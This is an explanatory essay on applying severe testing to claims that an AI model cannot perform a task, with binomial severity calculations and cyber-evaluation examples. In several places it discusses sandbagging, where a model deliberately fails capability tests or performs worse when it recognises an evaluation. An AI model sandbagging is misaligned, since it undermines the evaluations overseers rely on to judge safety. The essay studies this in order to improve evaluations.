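# Severe testing of claims that an AI model cannot perform a task

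## What does it mean to say that an AI model cannot do a task?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos developed severe testing, a standard for weighing evidence, within the philosophy of statistics. Under this standard, data support a claim only if the test would probably have produced less favorable results if the claim were false. Claims that an AI model cannot do something, such as find a security flaw in software or diagnose a patient from a written case, have become common. The usual evidence is that someone tested the model and it failed. That failure supports the claim only if the test would probably have revealed the ability in a model that had it.

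An inability claim is the claim that a given model cannot do a given task, under stated conditions and above a stated success rate. Such a claim can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer may need to make a safety case before releasing a model. The simplest argument for safety is that the model could not cause serious harm even if nobody tried to prevent it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an inability argument and says that developers at the time relied primarily on arguments of this kind.

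The tests behind these arguments are capability evaluations. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) describe them as tests of what AI systems can and cannot do, and distinguish them from studies of what happens when people use the systems in the real world. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, checks the outputs against some criterion, and reports a score, often the share of tasks or attempts on which the model succeeds (its success rate). A null result is a test in which the model does not show the ability the evaluator was looking for.

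A model's score also depends on how it is tested. The same model may fail when given a bare question and succeed when asked to break the problem into steps. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best it can do, through prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training. The techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include giving the model a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. Many of these need a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps during a test. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Testing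 that fails to reveal an ability is called under-elicitation. It is hard to rule out because, according to the institute, elicitation is partly a craft and current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

### The parts of an inability claim

Readers meet claims such as "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" in abstracts and headlines (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses this claim in a made-up example based on common practice. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with bare prompts, and the abstract leaves out the settings. A newspaper then shortens the result to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", without the details "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search", and a clinician who reads both the abstract and the newspaper reasonably believes it.

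Their audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models suggests that the omission is common. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts frame their conclusions around "AI" as a category rather than particular models. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclose anywhere in the full text whether the testers turned reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor do not conclude that the papers are wrong. They reran none of the tests, and a newer model with better tools might fail at diagnosis too.

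A completed form of the loose claim, with purely illustrative numbers, could run as follows:

> One named version of GPT-4o mini correctly diagnoses no more than 10% of cases drawn from a named collection of written clinical cases, whatever prompt two engineers could write and tune in a week. The model runs with reasoning off and without tools or web search, and it gives one answer of at most 2,000 words per case.

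This claim is less striking, but a reader can see what would refute it. It specifies the model, the tasks, the class of elicitation methods, the budget and the success rate. Omitting any of these changes what a null result could support.

A claim that a model cannot do a task depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, the mathematical function at its core. They treat everything else as background conditions: the prompt, the method for sampling words from the model's output probabilities, hidden instructions from the developer, content filters, and the harness. They admit that this is largely a convention. If a piece of software stays fixed in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, and a sufficiently elaborate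 harness may amount to a new model. The convention still matters because a claim that the model cannot do a task is different from a claim that a product built on it cannot, and a test of the product may provide little evidence about the model.

Most abilities that people care about are broader than any test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which a tester cannot (intelligence). The brief is aimed at companies that make broad claims from narrow tests, but the same problem arises when someone infers a broad inability from a narrow failure. According to *Position* (2025), evaluations routinely treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability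 Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a capability such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to narrower tasks and to neighbouring capabilities such as memory. On that view, a model that cannot continue number sequences has failed at one part of reasoning, but it doesn't follow that the model cannot reason. A claimant can avoid this problem by claiming only that the model fails at sequences of a described kind.

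The class of elicitation methods and the budget determine how hard someone must try to test the claim. Without them, the claim covers every prompt and tool anyone might devise, which no finite amount of testing can check. The budget includes both the words, queries or time the model may use on a task and the effort testers put into preparing it. How much is enough depends on the purpose of the claim. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that if the worry is human misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans could get out of the model, though they must then do at least as well as the likely attackers. One developer's policy, reproduced and graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly says that elicitation should reflect the resources of the actors the developer fears.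 The reviewers still wanted the developer to specify those resources. If the worry is instead that a model might act harmfully by itself, considering only what humans could elicit is not enough, since the model might use abilities that nobody had managed to draw out.

A claim that a model cannot do a task needs a threshold, p1, which the model's success rate is claimed not to exceed. "Cannot" can hardly mean "never succeeds". Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and strings words together at random. It would eventually answer any question correctly, but nobody would say it has the ability to do so. The right threshold depends on the task. A success rate of ten per cent would be poor for a diagnostician, but Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be cause for concern.

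### Harding and Sharadin's conditional account

The claim that a model cannot do a task is false if the model has the ability, so we need to know what it means to have the ability. Harding and Sharadin start from the distinction cognitive scientists draw between competence and performance. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability.

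Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners count a model as able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. They find this definition too generous because a model can succeed by coincidence. For example, if a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without adding anything. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained by the model's being directed at the task. As shorthand, they say that a model can do what it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They keep the quotation marks because they do not assume that language models have intentions.

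They propose a behavioural test for trying. If a model is trying, its output should change when something that matters to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as "what is" becoming "what is the sum of". The model instructed to say 57 fails the test because it also says 57 when asked to add 24 and 34. The answer doesn't have to be right, so a model can count as trying even if it fails at the task.

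They use this to derive a protocol. The evaluator chooses the tasks and the standard of success, runs the model on many tasks under several sets of background conditions, and discards every output on which the model did not try. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise.

The important step in arguing from failure to inability is discarding the trials in which the model did not try. Suppose that a model refuses 95 of 100 requests and gets the other five wrong. Only those five failures are evidence of inability, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks. They apply the same reasoning to the use of human ratings to train chat models to decline harmful requests. That training mostly makes the model try less often, without changing how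 often it succeeds when it does try, which would explain why a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. Similarly, a product with a perfect content filter cannot deliver a harmful answer, but the model inside it is still able to produce one.

They count a retrained model as a different model, but if very little retraining is enough to produce success, they accept this as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. An inability claim should therefore state whether the elicitation methods it covers include further training and, if so, how much.

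The account leaves a tester with two difficulties. First, the protocol's last step requires that there be no set of background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, but testers try only several sets. Whether those sets can stand in for the rest depends on how well the testers searched, which a definition of capability cannot settle. Second, the protocol can mistake deliberate failure for inability. A model that added one to every sum on purpose would pass the behavioural test for trying, because its answers would change with the numbers and stay the same under rewording. The protocol would then count those answers as honest failures. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether a model is trying, and suggest that investigators may sometimes have to look at its internal workings.

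### How a model that has the ability can still fail

A null result may have any of these causes, and more than one may be at work in the same test.

- Poor prompt: the tester demands a one-line diagnosis, and the model would have found the right one if the prompt had let it reason first.
- Missing tools: the task is to repair a program, and the model has no means of running it.
- Exhausted budget: the test stops at its word limit when the model is six steps into a ten-step job.
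- Refusal: the model declines to write a phishing email that it could have written well.
- Faulty task or grader: Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at coding between two updates because the grader could not cope with a superficial change in how the model laid out its code.
- Bad luck: a model that solves the problem one time in four gets a single attempt and misses.
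- Strategic underperformance, or sandbagging: a model recognises a test for hacking skills and does badly because it is a test.

Testers can fix some of these causes easily and others hardly at all. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of bad luck, but they do not supply a missing tool or correct a grader that marks right answers wrong. A long run of failures can therefore be very weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. Refusal and sandbagging are also failures to try in Harding and Sharadin's sense, though refusals, at least, are usually visible in the transcript. How often each cause occurs, and which testing methods avoid it, are empirical questions.

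### Why a success proves more than a failure

To say that an AI model cannot do a task is to claim that it would not succeed reliably enough under any set of conditions within the claim's stated scope. A failed test is evidence about only the conditions tested, whereas reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that the model can do the task. In Barnett and Thiergart's words, a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability, and so gives a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems that can attack computer networks, likewise describes each of developers' own evaluations as a lower bound that an outsider with a better harness or more compute can exceed.

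Barnett and Thiergart illustrate the danger with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, the model exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. With a new harness from a project named Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The 5% score gave no sign that the model could do so much better. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have elicited hidden abilities from models long after release, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) records that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after deployment.

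Still, "conclusively" is a little strong. A success can be a coincidence, as with the model that had orders to say 57, or a result of memorisation. Harding and Sharadin mention a standard set of cause-and-effect problems that GPT-4 had largely memorised, so its good score there revealed little about causal reasoning. Barnett and Thiergart themselves doubt how far a success on a test carries over to real tasks. One success also shows only that the success rate is above zero. If the claim was that the model succeeds in no more than 10% of cases, a single success in a long series does not refute it. The asymmetry between success and failure remains, because a tester can check for these problems by setting new tasks of the same kind. Testers cannot check a failure in a comparable way from the transcript alone, since it may look much the same whether the model lacks the ability or the prompt was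 poor.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited its capabilities optimally. That seems right for an unbounded claim ("no one will ever get this model to do it"). It is less damaging to a claim that names its methods and budget, which only requires elicitation at least as good as the best within the stated class. Barnett and Thiergart allow that this is possible in principle for misuse, if evaluators can outdo attackers. They doubt that evaluators do so in practice, and think it is harder still once attackers have a copy of the model and can work on it as freely as the evaluators did. They also write that a failure to elicit a capability does not "on its own" provide strong evidence of its absence. For the failure to be strong evidence, we also need to know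 how often the same test finds the ability in models that have it.

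## When does a claim pass a severe test?

The requirement that a test should usually find an ability that exists is one case of a general rule about evidence. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) illustrates the rule with an exam. A student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that she has mastered most of the material, because someone who had not would be very unlikely to do so well. The same score on an easy exam would be weak evidence, because a student who knew little could have earned it.

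On their definition, a claim H passes a severe test T with data x if two conditions hold:

- S-1: the data x agree with H.
- S-2: if H were false, T would very probably have given a result that agreed less well with H than x does.

S-2 is equivalent to requiring that, if H were false, a result that agreed with H at least as well as x does would be very improbable. S-1 alone is a weak requirement, since a high score agrees with mastery no matter how easy the exam was.

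Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, give a second example, which is closer to a null result. George weighs himself on several good scales before a trip to Paris and again when he returns, and none shows a change. The scales easily register the difference when he picks up a potato weighing a tenth of a pound. We can reasonably infer that George has gained no more than some small amount δ that the scales would easily detect, but not that he has gained nothing at all.

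Mayo and Spanos think the readings are evidence about George because it would be a preposterous coincidence if all the scales worked on objects of known weight and gave wrong readings only for him. Philosophers call this an argument from coincidence. Mayo and Spanos agree that anyone who always draws inferences like this one will rarely be wrong, but they think this defense doesn't explain why the readings are evidence about George in particular.

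Mayo and Spanos derive two principles from the definition. Under the weak severity principle, data are not good evidence for a claim if the test had very little chance of showing the claim to be false even if it was. Under the full (or strong) severity principle, data are good evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test with those data. A person could accept the weak principle and reject the strong one, as Mayo and Spanos suggest Popper may have done. Under either principle, the burden is on the person who claims to have evidence.

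Severity belongs to a test, a result and a claim taken together, which Mayo and Spanos write as SEV(T, x, H). Calling George's scales severe makes no sense without saying what someone wants to infer from them. The readings are good evidence that he has gained no more than half a pound, but hardly any evidence that he has gained no more than a thousandth of a pound. Mayo and Spanos describe severity as a measure of how well someone has probed a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true.

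Mayo and Spanos note that severity must be balanced against informativeness, because a trivially true claim passes with maximal severity. For example, the claim that a model succeeds on at most 100% of tasks would pass any test.

### Popper and Neyman

The idea of a severe test comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they result from serious attempts to refute it. But Popper denied that surviving these attempts gives us a reason to rely on the theory. He thought it showed only that the theory has a good record so far and may be true. Mayo and Spanos disagree, because they count a test as good only if it is unlikely to lead us into error, and judging that already involves inductive reasoning (drawing conclusions that go beyond the data).

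Mayo developed this position in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and returned to it in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) collects reviews of the later book. In his review, the psychologist Brian Haig, who supports Mayo's approach, says that Popper gave little detail about how to construct strong tests and that Mayo uses statistics to supply it.

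The statistics come largely from Jerzy Neyman, who developed a theory of hypothesis testing with Egon Pearson in the 1930s. In a Neyman–Pearson test, the tester states a null hypothesis (for example, that a drug has no effect) and chooses a cut-off. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the data fall beyond the cut-off and accepts it otherwise. Neyman usually treated accepting a hypothesis as a decision about how to act that need not involve believing it.

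Mayo and Spanos found a different attitude in three articles that Neyman published between 1955 and 1957. In 1955, criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, he wrote that it was "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a reliable test had failed to reject it. He argued that the failure confirmed nothing if the test had only a slim chance of detecting a departure from the hypothesis, but that the situation would be radically different if that chance were, say, greater than 0.95. In 1957 he similarly complained that the statistician Ronald Fisher moved too automatically from an unremarkable result to the conclusion that the null hypothesis was right.

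Neyman's warning applies to a model that fails a capability evaluation if we replace "departure from the hypothesis" with "ability". The chance he had in mind is the power of the test. Power is the probability, set before the data are collected, that the test will detect a departure of a given size. Mayo and Spanos accept his reasoning but think power is too coarse for judging a result once the data are in.

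### Ms Rosy

They show this with an invented example. Someone wants to know whether the mean μ of some quantity, which we can imagine to be the concentration of lead in people's blood, is greater than 12. The null hypothesis is that μ is at most 12. The tester takes 100 measurements and knows that individual measurements have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error (the typical distance between the sample mean and the true mean) is 2/√100 = 0.2. The test statistic d(X) is the number of standard errors by which the sample mean exceeds 12:

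d(X) = (sample mean − 12) / 0.2

The tester rejects the null hypothesis if d(X) is greater than 1.96, which happens when the sample mean is above about 12.4. If μ were exactly 12, the tester would reject the null hypothesis 2.5% of the time.

Suppose that the sample mean is 12.3. Then d(x0), the observed value of the statistic, is 1.5, and the tester does not reject the null hypothesis. Ms Rosy, who takes an optimistic view of such results, concludes that any excess over 12 is at most 0.1, or in other words that μ ≤ 12.1. To find out how severely her claim has passed, we use the formula for a result that falls short of the cut-off:

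SEV(μ ≤ μ1) = P(d(X) > d(x0); μ = μ1)

This is the probability that the sample mean would have been higher than it was if the true mean were μ1. (The semicolon means "calculated on the assumption that".) If the true mean were 12.1, the observed 12.3 would be one standard error above it, and a sample mean is higher than that only 16% of the time. So "μ ≤ 12.1" passes with a severity of 0.16. Even if there were an excess of 0.1, the tester would get a result this low or lower 84% of the time, so the result is poor evidence that there is no such excess.

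The same data are very good evidence for the more modest claim "μ ≤ 13". If the true mean were 13, the observed 12.3 would be three and a half standard errors below it, and the sample mean would almost certainly have been higher. Mayo and Spanos give the severity of this claim as 0.9997. One can also choose a severity first and find the claim that reaches it. For a severity of 0.95, that claim is "μ ≤ 12.63".

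The figure 12.63 is also the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so this part of the theory involves no new arithmetic. But Mayo and Spanos object that a confidence interval treats all the values inside it alike, when the data are much better evidence against some of them than against others. They prefer to report the severity of several claims, including some that the data do not support.

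Ms Rosy's claim is false if the true mean is any value above 12.1, such as 12.2 or 14. It is enough to calculate the severity at 12.1, because a higher true mean would make a sample mean above 12.3 even more probable. The severity for every true mean above 12.1 is therefore at least as high as it is at 12.1.

### Why severity differs from power

The power of this test to detect a true mean of 12.2 is 0.169. Power does not depend on the data, so it is the same whether the sample mean falls just short of the cut-off or far below it. Mayo and Spanos compare three results for which the tester would not reject the null hypothesis. The final column gives the claim that each result supports with a severity of 0.95.

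| Sample mean | d(x0) | Power at μ = 12.2 | Severity of "μ ≤ 12.2" | Claim with severity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.39 | 1.95 | 0.169 | 0.171 | μ ≤ 12.72 |
| 12.30 | 1.50 | 0.169 | 0.309 | μ ≤ 12.63 |
| 12.10 | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.691 | μ ≤ 12.43 |

The sample mean of 12.39 is just below the cut-off, so its severity is almost equal to the power. Any result below the cut-off has a severity at least as high as the power, so a null result from a high-power test is always good evidence. A null result from a low-power test can also be good evidence if it is far enough below the cut-off. With a sample mean of 11.8, for example, "μ ≤ 12.2" would pass with a severity of 0.977, even though the test had only a 17% chance of detecting a mean of 12.2.

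An evaluator of AI models can run into the same problem. Suppose she decides in advance to report an ability if a model solves at least five of a hundred tasks. One model solves four and another solves none. Neither reaches the cut-off, and the test had the same power for both, but solving none is stronger evidence of inability than solving four.

Power is still the right thing to calculate when planning a test, because there is no result yet. In another example with a standard deviation of 2, Mayo and Spanos calculate that a tester needs about 262 measurements to have a 90% chance of detecting an excess of 0.4. They say that if a sample that large is not feasible, there is reason to question the value of the inquiry.

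When the result is beyond the cut-off, high power instead weakens the evidence for a large effect. In their 2011 chapter, Mayo and Spanos compare a very sensitive test to a fishing net with a mesh so fine that it catches one-inch guppies. Knowing only that the net caught a fish gives us poor evidence that the fish is nine inches long. Claims that an AI model can do something need the same caution when they rest on one success in thousands of attempts.

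### The conditions applied to an inability claim

Mayo and Spanos wrote about scientific hypotheses, so applying their conditions to an AI model takes some translation. Let H be an inability claim with a threshold p1, a stated class of elicitation methods and a stated budget. The conditions then become:

- S-1: the model succeeded rarely enough in the test to agree with H.
- S-2: if some method in the stated class would have taken the model above p1, the test would very probably have produced more successes than it did.

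To check S-2, we have to suppose that the model has the ability and ask what this test would have shown. Testers can use p1 and the number of attempts to calculate the chance of missing the ability by bad luck. They usually have no such formula for the chance that their method fails to bring it out.

GPT-4 Turbo's attempts to exploit buffer overflows are a rare case in which we can check a claim of inability against later results. Suppose someone had inferred from its original score of 5% that it could exploit no more than 10% of these flaws with any harness. The score agreed with that claim, so S-1 held, but results with the Naptime harness later showed that the claim was false. Running the original test again would probably have given another score near 5%, because the score did not depend on what the model could do with better tools. The test could not have exposed the error, so S-2 failed.

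We could not see that S-2 failed until someone built a better harness. An evaluator has to judge S-2 without that later result, and often cannot calculate a probability. Mayo and Spanos intend their standard to cover such cases, and give the example of our ordinary judgements about how difficult an exam is. George's scales are another example. We don't need the exact probability that the scales would have missed a gain of half a pound, because the potato is a good enough reason to think they would have registered it.

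For an AI model, the counterpart of the potato is a positive control, a model known to have the ability and tested in the same way. If the test brings out the ability in the control, there is some reason to think it would have done so in the model under study, if that model had the ability too. The tester can then describe the severity in rough terms, such as "fairly good for short programs and poor for long ones". If the tester has no reason at all to think the test would have found the ability, we can conclude from the weak principle, without needing a number for the severity, that the null result is not good evidence of inability.

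If the claim that a model cannot do a task fails to pass a severe test, it doesn't follow that the model can do it. Mayo and Spanos point out that a claim and its denial can both fail to pass with high severity. When a model repeatedly fails a badly designed test, "the model can do this" fails S-1 because the results don't agree with it, and "the model cannot do this" fails S-2, so the test doesn't settle whether the model has the ability.

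A severity of 0.95 also does not mean there is a 95% probability that the model lacks the ability. That probability would depend on how plausible the ability was before the test, which Bayesian methods require as a starting point and Mayo's approach leaves out.

### Claims that can be false in many ways

Applying S-2 requires judging what would probably have happened if the claim were false. This is manageable for Ms Rosy's claim, because the ways it could be false lie along a single line, with the worst case at one end. But an inability claim can be false because a prompt nobody tried, a tool nobody supplied, or a short course of further training would let the model perform the task. It isn't obvious that "if the claim were false" describes a single situation in which a test result has a probability.

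Robert (2011) makes this objection from a Bayesian perspective in *Error and Inference*, a review of Mayo and Spanos's edited book of the same name. Mayo had criticised Bayesians for needing a "catchall" hypothesis. To calculate a hypothesis's probability, they must consider what the data would look like if it were false, which means considering every possible rival, including those nobody has thought of. Robert replies that Mayo needs the catchall too, because her definition refers to the probability of a result if H is false. He also thinks the catchall is less of a problem in practice than she does, because a statistician who rejects a hypothesis needs a definite alternative to continue analysing the data.

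Robert also worries about claims where the values that would make the claim true border directly on those that would make it false. If the true value is only just over the boundary, no test is very likely to detect the difference. Mayo and Spanos's own numbers illustrate this. With a sample mean of 12.3, the claim "μ ≤ 12.3" passes with a severity of only 0.5, and the bound has to rise to 12.63 for the severity to reach 0.95. A tester can therefore get high severity by making a weaker claim, but not for a claim whose boundary is very close to the sample mean.

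Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, makes the objection formal. Mayo gives no general method for constructing the probability of a result if H is false. Dale's example is the claim that every flip of a coin lands heads. However many times we flip the coin, some slight bias away from "always heads" would very probably produce no tails. With 1,000 flips, a coin that lands tails once in 20,000 throws would show no tails about 95% of the time. On a strict reading of the definition, nobody could ever severely test the claim, even though a single tail would refute it. One could average over all the possible biases, but that would require weighting them, for example with a Bayesian prior, and Mayo wants to avoid priors.

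Dale's remedy is to count possibilities instead of using probability. Ten coin flips have 1,024 possible results, and the claim "always heads" allows only one of them, so Dale calls ten heads in a row severely surprising. This would be a poor standard for AI evaluations, because ten failures in a row would be just as surprising, in Dale's sense, whether the testers had used a hopeless prompt or the best one available. The count depends only on the claim and the number of attempts. S-2 is useful because it also depends on how good the test was.

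According to *Confirming the Null* (Dale, 2023), data confirm a claim when a confidence interval lies wholly inside the range of values that the claim allows, and refute it when the interval lies wholly outside that range. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. No interval can fit inside a single point, so data can never confirm that an effect is exactly zero. They can confirm that the effect is smaller than some margin, and Dale argues that tests of this kind satisfy Mayo's requirements. Similarly, no finite number of failures could confirm that a model's success rate is exactly zero, but it might be possible to confirm that the rate is no more than 10%. So an inability claim could not pass without the threshold p1, which also avoids quibbles about lucky guesses.

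The threshold deals with the success rate, but not with all the prompts and tools that might raise it. Mayo and Spanos generally handle open-ended possibilities by looking for specific errors one at a time. In *The Error-Statistical Philosophy*, they list six kinds of error, including mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine one, getting the value of a parameter wrong, and relying on false assumptions in a statistical model. For each error, a tester can frame a narrow claim that the error is absent. It is then much clearer what would make the claim false, and the tester can ask whether the test would have revealed the error if it were present.

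Evaluators can test whether a null result has an explanation other than inability. Suppose a model fails to repair a set of broken programs. The evaluators read the transcripts to see whether it refused, double the word limit to see whether it ran out of space, and mark a sample of its answers by hand to see whether the grader was faulty. If each check would probably have detected the problem, and none did, they can rule out these three explanations of the failure.

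Dale demands a weighting of all the possibilities before the testers combine these narrow conclusions and infer that the model cannot repair the programs. They would need weights to take an average, but they can use the worst case instead. Suppose that, for every way the inability claim could be false, the testing as a whole would have revealed it with a probability of at least 0.9. Then the claim passes with a severity of at least 0.9. This extends the reasoning that allowed us to test Ms Rosy's claim only at 12.1. Dale's coin remains a problem because its worst case comes as close as we like to "always heads", but a threshold removes that difficulty.

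However, the worst case has to cover every way in which the claim could be false, so Robert's objection applies here too. An unbounded claim, such as that nobody will ever get the model to repair the programs, could be false because a method that no one has invented yet would work. In practice this is the catchall again, and testers can't remove it by looking for one error at a time. Naming the methods and the budget excludes most of these possibilities, but even a claim about any prompt that two engineers could write in a week covers a huge number of prompts. The testers would need some reason to think that the prompts they tried did nearly as well as the best of the others.

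Looking for one error at a time can also miss errors that combine. Perhaps the model can repair the programs only if it has both a command line and a prompt that tells it to check its work. The testers give it a command line with a bare prompt, and it fails. They then give it the better prompt without a command line, and it fails again. Each check seems to rule out one explanation for the failure, but the claim that the model cannot do the task is false. To avoid this mistake, the testers have to try the remedies together. Six remedies, each either included or left out, make 64 combinations.

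A third weakness arises only when the thing being tested can respond to the test. Mayo and Spanos ask rhetorically whether scales read our minds and mislead us just when we don't know the weight. A language model, though, processes the text of the test, and it might perform worse when that text looks like an evaluation. The same test's success on other models would then be a much weaker reason to trust it on this one.

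These problems affect the strong principle much more than the weak one. A critic can show that a null result is poor evidence by finding one realistic way the model could have had the ability and still failed the test. Anyone using the result as evidence of inability has to address every such way within the scope of the claim.

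## How much does a run of failures rule out?

A model that has an ability may still fail through bad luck, and testers can calculate how likely that is. Suppose that every attempt at a task succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attempts don't affect one another. The number of successes X in n attempts then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. An inability claim with the threshold p1 is the claim that p ≤ p1. If the model succeeds k times, Mayo and Spanos's formula for a result that falls short of the cut-off becomes:

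SEV(p ≤ p1) = P(X > k; p1)

This is the probability that a model with a success rate of exactly p1 would have succeeded more often than the tested model did. As with Ms Rosy's claim, calculating it at the boundary is enough.

The formula is simplest when the model never succeeds. A model with a success rate of p1 fails one attempt with probability 1 − p1, and fails n in a row with probability (1 − p1)^n. In every other case it succeeds at least once, so:

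SEV(p ≤ p1) = 1 − (1 − p1)^n

| Threshold p1 | Severity after 10 failures | Failures needed for severity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2,995 |

Ten failures in a row are good evidence only that the model succeeds at most about a quarter of the time. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts would fail all ten 60% of the time.

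A claim can still be supported after an occasional success, but it takes more attempts. For the threshold 0.05, reaching a severity of 0.95 takes 59 attempts with no successes, 93 with one and 124 with two. The same formula applies to a hundred different tasks drawn at random from a large collection, where p is the share of the collection that the model would solve. In the earlier example of two models that both fell short of a cut-off of five solved tasks, the claim "p ≤ 0.05" passes with a severity of 0.994 for the model that solved none and only 0.56 for the model that solved four.

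### The rule of three

Doctors have a shortcut for this calculation, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand proposed in 1983. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

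The 3 comes from setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p1)^n, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p1) = −2.996. For small p1, ln(1 − p1) is close to −p1, so p1 is roughly 3/n. The rule gives 0.30 for ten attempts, where the exact figure is 0.26, and 0.030 for a hundred, where the exact figure is 0.0295.

Medical researchers reached this rule by the same reasoning, without Mayo's philosophy. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* obtains 3/n by assigning a probability of 0.95 to seeing more events than those observed, which is equivalent to the severity formula. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard exact confidence limit for a proportion, and show that no other popular non-Bayesian method leads to it. They also warn against treating three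 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of events to expect in future. The bound applies to the underlying rate, and if that rate were 3/n, the next n attempts would produce more than three events about 35% of the time.

### A simulated network attack

Some closely watched failures in AI testing come from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

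A model with a true success rate of 0.3 would fail all ten attempts only 2.8% of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of 0.1 would fail all ten 35% of the time. Mythos Preview's rate might be that low, since its three successes in ten attempts are strong evidence only that the rate exceeds about 0.09. At a rate of 0.1, it would have the same 35% chance of failing every attempt if the experiment were repeated.

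AISI gave the earlier models different numbers of attempts and different token budgets (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). None of the models finished. The severities below come from applying the binomial formula to the attempts AISI lists.

| Models | Budget per attempt | Failed attempts | Severity of "p ≤ 0.1" | Severity of "p ≤ 0.3" | Claim with severity 0.95 |
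|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 100 million tokens | 10 | 0.65 | 0.97 | p ≤ 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 100 million tokens | 5 | 0.41 | 0.83 | p ≤ 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 10 million tokens | 15 | 0.79 | 0.995 | p ≤ 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 million tokens | 10 | 0.65 | 0.97 | p ≤ 0.26 |

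For four of these models, the failures at the full budget are consistent with a success rate above 40%. The same models made more attempts at the 10-million-token budget, but those attempts support a claim about that budget only. AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised the budget up to the 100-million limit, so results at the smaller budget are a poor guide to results at the larger one.

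AISI claims only that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, not that the others cannot. Even a ranking based on complete solutions would be weakly supported. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had ten attempts at the full budget. If both had the same success rate and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time.

The number of steps completed gives more information than the count of finished attacks. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The binomial formula ignores this, counting an attempt that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 3 as the same failure. Still, an average of 16 steps is hard to turn into a probability of finishing. A little luck or a larger budget might be enough if every step is about as hard as the last, but more attempts won't help if the model lacks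 a skill that step 17 requires.

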